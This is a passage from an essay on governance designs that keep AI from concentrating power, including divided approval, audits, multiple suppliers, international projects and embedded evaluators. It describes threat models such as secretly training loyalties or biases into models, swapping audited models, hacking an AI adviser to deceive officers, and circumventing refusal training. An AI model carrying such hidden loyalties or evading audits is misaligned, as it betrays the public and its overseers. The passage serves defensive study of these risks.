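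| Misuse | Whose agreement it needs at first | Whose agreement it needs afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the system to reject claims from towns that voted for the opposition | The director | The director, the commissioner, the auditor and the testing firm |
| Replacing the approved model with an altered copy | The company | The computing center, the auditor and the testing firm |
| Training a hidden bias into the model | The company | The company, the auditor and the testing firm, or just the company if the tests miss the bias |

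The third row is the weak point because the company can still act alone if it can hide a bias well enough, no matter how many people approve the instructions.

The count also assumes that the offices decide independently, so it means much less if one president can dismiss the director, the commissioner and the auditor. Dividing control can also delay urgent corrections, since a director who finds a harmful mistake in the instructions has to wait for the commissioner. The director could have the power to make an emergency change that lapses after a week.

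### Binding AI to the law

A developer can train an AI system to follow the law even when the person in charge orders otherwise. Forethought recommends writing this rule into the model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave, and into contracts between developers and governments. A contract helps because a minister can't change it alone.

However, giving a new model a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so developers need to prohibit it separately. In one of Forethought's scenarios, managers reject extra ethical limits on their AI because these would slow engineers down. The AI then obeys any lawful order, which could include an order to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive.

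The system also needs a rule for when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. A sensible default would be to continue routine work and refuse anything irreversible until the court has ruled. An AI that administers benefits would keep paying people, and a military robot would hold its fire. Waiting can also do harm, but it would hinder a coup, which usually depends on immediate obedience.

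Forethought suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, leaving human soldiers to deal with any uprising. This rule is simpler than requiring the weapons to obey the whole law, and testers can check it more easily, though it will also have hard cases. An army could also put small groups of robots under different officers, so that a general could command many robots only through people who might refuse.

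There is little evidence that such rules would hold. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but Forethought noted in 2025 that determined users could still get around the training. A single request may also look innocent, since someone has to find a security flaw before either fixing or exploiting it. Developers therefore need to keep logs and look for patterns across many sessions. If the rules make a system refuse too much ordinary work, a leader who wants to remove them will have a good excuse.

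### Searching for secret loyalties

Auditors can look for goals that a model hides during ordinary tests. Forethought wants independent auditors to see the model's internal workings, training data, training code and the full history of changes to that code. Inserting a hidden loyalty may require unusual techniques, which are easier to spot in the code and data than in the model's answers.

A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues supports the case for giving auditors deep access. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The experiment was small, and a developer who expected an audit would probably hide a loyalty more carefully. Forethought wants researchers to build on this work.

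If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought's fallback is to let an internal team see everything and outside auditors see less. This arrangement is much weaker, because the internal team works for the executives it may need to accuse. An audit can also fail if the auditors use AI tools from the developer they are auditing, because those tools may share the loyalty the audit is meant to detect. Auditors should also use another developer's tools.

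Developers can also make loyalties harder to insert. Different teams can control different stages of training, and at least two people can review every change to the code. After an audit, several organizations can each store a digital fingerprint of the model. This is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. A matching fingerprint proves that the benefits agency is running the model that was audited, though the auditors may have missed something.

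### Buying from several suppliers

An audit can miss a hidden loyalty, so a government shouldn't depend on one model. If five companies each supply a fifth of an army's robots, a company that hides a loyalty in its robots affects only that fifth. But if all five use the same developer's AI to design or pilot their robots, that developer could corrupt the whole army. Forethought therefore recommends buying from several AI developers as well as several manufacturers.

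Even a fifth of an army's robots could be enough for a coup if the rest stood by. The other suppliers' robots therefore need orders to protect parliament and the courts, and people need an off-switch that doesn't depend on an AI's judgment. But if one person could switch off the whole army, that person could disable the units defending the government, so switching off more than one supplier's robots should require several people's approval.

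Users can also undo the diversity if they all choose the best product. In another of Forethought's scenarios, an army has several AI advisers, but most officers use the most capable one. Plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded. The army could limit how many officers use any one adviser, but some would then get worse advice.

No army has tested this design against a real plot, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Having several suppliers also offers no protection if the robots are openly loyal to the president, because he would then control all five companies' fleets.

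### Sharing access to powerful AI

If only the executive has the best AI, courts and legislators may be unable to check how the executive uses it. Forethought proposes sharing access differently depending on what the AI can do.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Planning and strategy | Usually the public, or at least all political parties, auditors and the developer's staff |
| Finding security flaws | First the people who protect critical systems, then others |
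| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Designing weapons | A small number of people, overseen by several government bodies |

Access to the same model doesn't give everyone the same power. If a ministry can run a thousand copies for every one that parliament can afford, parliament will still have far less power. Parliament therefore needs its own computing budget that the ministry can't cut.

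Public research computing gives more people the means to run and test AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives two examples: the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe. In 2022 the BigScience collaboration released an openly licensed language model trained on a public supercomputer. Training a model as capable as the leading ones would be much harder, because only a handful of companies and states have large enough computing clusters. But testing a model takes far less computing than training one, so a modest public center could still help universities and auditors check the companies' models. A government that funds the center could deny its critics computing time, so the center should have funding for several years and an independent panel to allocate the time.

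Open weights divide control further, because nobody can take them back. A newspaper that loses its AI supplier can run an open model on rented computers. That model can be nearly as capable as the best ones. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model, it said the model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. But the newspaper still depends on developers continuing to publish new models. Some developers also call a model open while withholding its data and code, which critics call openwashing. Auditors need both the data and the code to search for secret loyalties.

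Communities can also govern part of an AI system. Members of a data cooperative decide together how others may use their data. Hospitals can use federated learning to train a shared model without pooling patient records. Garrido-Merchán argues that Elinor Ostrom's design principles fit such arrangements. Copying a data set doesn't use it up, but someone has to maintain it, and people who use it without helping can exhaust those who maintain it.

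Classifying these groups by Ostrom's principles doesn't show that they will last or keep up with the companies. Their best protection is probably the power to refuse access to their data. A hospital cooperative can withhold records that a developer can't get elsewhere, but a group whose data is easy to replace has little to bargain with.

### Does sharing capability spread danger?

The main objection to open weights is that a model that can help design a virus becomes more dangerous as more people get it. The objection is right for models like this, because users can train away the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model.

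The objection that dividing control spreads dangerous capabilities is much weaker against designs that divide approval, inspection and the power to stop the system. A commissioner who must approve an instruction doesn't learn how to make a virus, and neither does a judge who can suspend the system. Auditors with deep access could leak something, but they add only a few people to the many employees who could already do so.

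Forethought thinks a dangerous capability should never belong to just one actor, because nobody else could then check how that actor uses it. It proposes sharing the capability with several trusted bodies and having more than one of them monitor its use. Giving nobody access works only if nobody can get around the safeguards, since a person who did could secretly become the only user.

Most models can be open without much danger. For the others, a developer could hold back the weights until tests show that releasing them would add little to what criminals can already do. People would depend on the developer in the meantime, which is reasonable if releasing the weights earlier would give criminals a new way to make a virus.

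### One frontier project or several

Some people want a single national project to replace the competing companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work.

Competing projects have a reason to rush and neglect safety. Merging the Western projects would remove that pressure among them, but regulation could also reduce it, and rivals have a reason to expose one another's faults. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling the West's computers might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at a dangerous point. But China might merge its own projects in response, and pausing would be politically hard for a project created to beat China.

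A single project would also give thieves fewer systems to attack. If four projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one would lose them would be about 34 percent, by the same arithmetic as for the virus laboratories. A single project would be safer unless its own risk was higher than that, which is possible because it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. The government could also help several projects improve their security.

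The strongest argument for having several projects is the danger of capture. If there were only one project, no outsider would have comparable expertise to find a secret loyalty in its models. No competitor would push it to sell its best systems to the public, and the government and the army would depend on one supplier. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that a government can take over a company that grows too powerful, but this check doesn't apply to a project that the government leads.

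Forethought guesses that centralizing AI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but Forethought is very unsure. That seems right for a national project. Regulators can reduce racing and theft while leaving several projects in place, but a single project that became very powerful could ignore the checks on it. This conclusion would change if only one project could be made secure, or if each additional project added a substantial chance of creating an uncontrollable AI.

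### An Intelsat for AI

An international project would have one developer with several governments in charge. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases this idea on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 and allocated votes in proportion to each member's use of the network. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent.

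However, the United States needed 12.5 percent of the votes beyond its own for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so it needed some European support. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some decisions, including those on budgets and launches, so the Europeans could not block them forever. Intelsat reached every continent by 1969. New terms in 1973 limited the United States to 40 percent of the votes.

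Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, would found the project, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

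The two-thirds rule could be weaker than it looks. Companies and other new members could buy up to 23 percent of the project, but companies couldn't vote. If companies bought that entire 23 percent and the project counted only countries' votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the vote. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone and need only five other founders to agree.

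The plan would also put half of the project's data centers outside the United States and give all the founding governments access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would take six of the nine. These safeguards would make the system hard to misuse and easy to stop, as in the benefits agency. But the project has to unlock the weights to run the model, so a country that seized a working data center might get around the encryption.

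Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share control. The United States did so because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries' consent for ground stations. Intelsat is weaker evidence that a country would keep sharing control once it had AGI, because it might no longer need its partners. The draft treaty would leave the final terms unsettled until as late as five years after AGI. Allies would do better to secure their switches and their parts of the weights before training begins.

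An international project is safer from capture than a national one, but it is doubtful that it would be better than several well-regulated companies. The 2026 proposal tentatively favors an international project but raises concerns about bureaucracy and concentrated power. In a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader doubted that such a project could keep its technology from spreading. Since nobody has shown how to prevent theft or capture in a project of this size, governments should work out the plan for an international project in detail but keep several developers for now.

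### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have begun to give outsiders internal access to inspect their work. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

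METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

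A committee of Britain's House of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing information could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. This request is reasonable, since a committee can check evidence without publishing it.

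OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these arrangements fall short of that promise.

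SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is the most serious, because METR can inspect but not stop anything, and Anthropic can end the inspection. Companies can also decline voluntary tests. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic did so in September when a British institute wanted to test its latest model. METR's work still has some value as a check. The committee knew what to ask for because METR had disclosed that evidence was missing.

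Inspection from inside a company matters most for models the public never sees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would keep the models away from criminals but give the companies exclusive access.

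A British MP has since asked about a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. The December 3 answer, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), did not confirm the decision or the proposals. If a company holds back a model, assessors should stay inside the company for as long as its staff use the model.

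### Overlapping laws and the gaps between them

Several governments already regulate frontier AI developers or will soon. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main state laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new EU dates.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
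|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Meet safety requirements that depend on how people use the system |

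Duplicated work is a fair objection to having several regulators, but some of the duplication takes little extra work. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send the same facts to California. Reporting to several offices also makes it harder for one official friendly to the company to suppress a report. Audits are more expensive because few people can do them well, so states should accept one another's audits and ask only for whatever is missing.

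Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Those laws would provide a second check if a president weakened the federal regulator. One proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. This would answer SE Gyges's objection that a company can send its assessors home, but the evaluators would depend on the government, so independent assessors should stay alongside them.

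Having many regulators can also leave gaps. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that privacy, product safety, competition and security laws each cover part of AI, with no agreement on who is responsible for what. Regulators also concentrate on how people use finished systems, after developers have made the important design choices. The paper proposes a remedy that is also polycentric, a federal arrangement with checks and balances among people, companies, the state and AI systems.

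A legislature can look for gaps by checking which law covers each of the six powers. In the benefits agency example, the state laws would make a large developer publish its safety framework and report incidents, and the Illinois audits could add an outside inspection. But these duties would not stop the agency's director from changing the instructions to reject claims from opposition towns. Europe's law comes closer to covering this because it regulates how people use AI, but its high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027. Until a broader law covers such changes, the legislature can amend the law that governs the agency to require the commissioner's approval for them.
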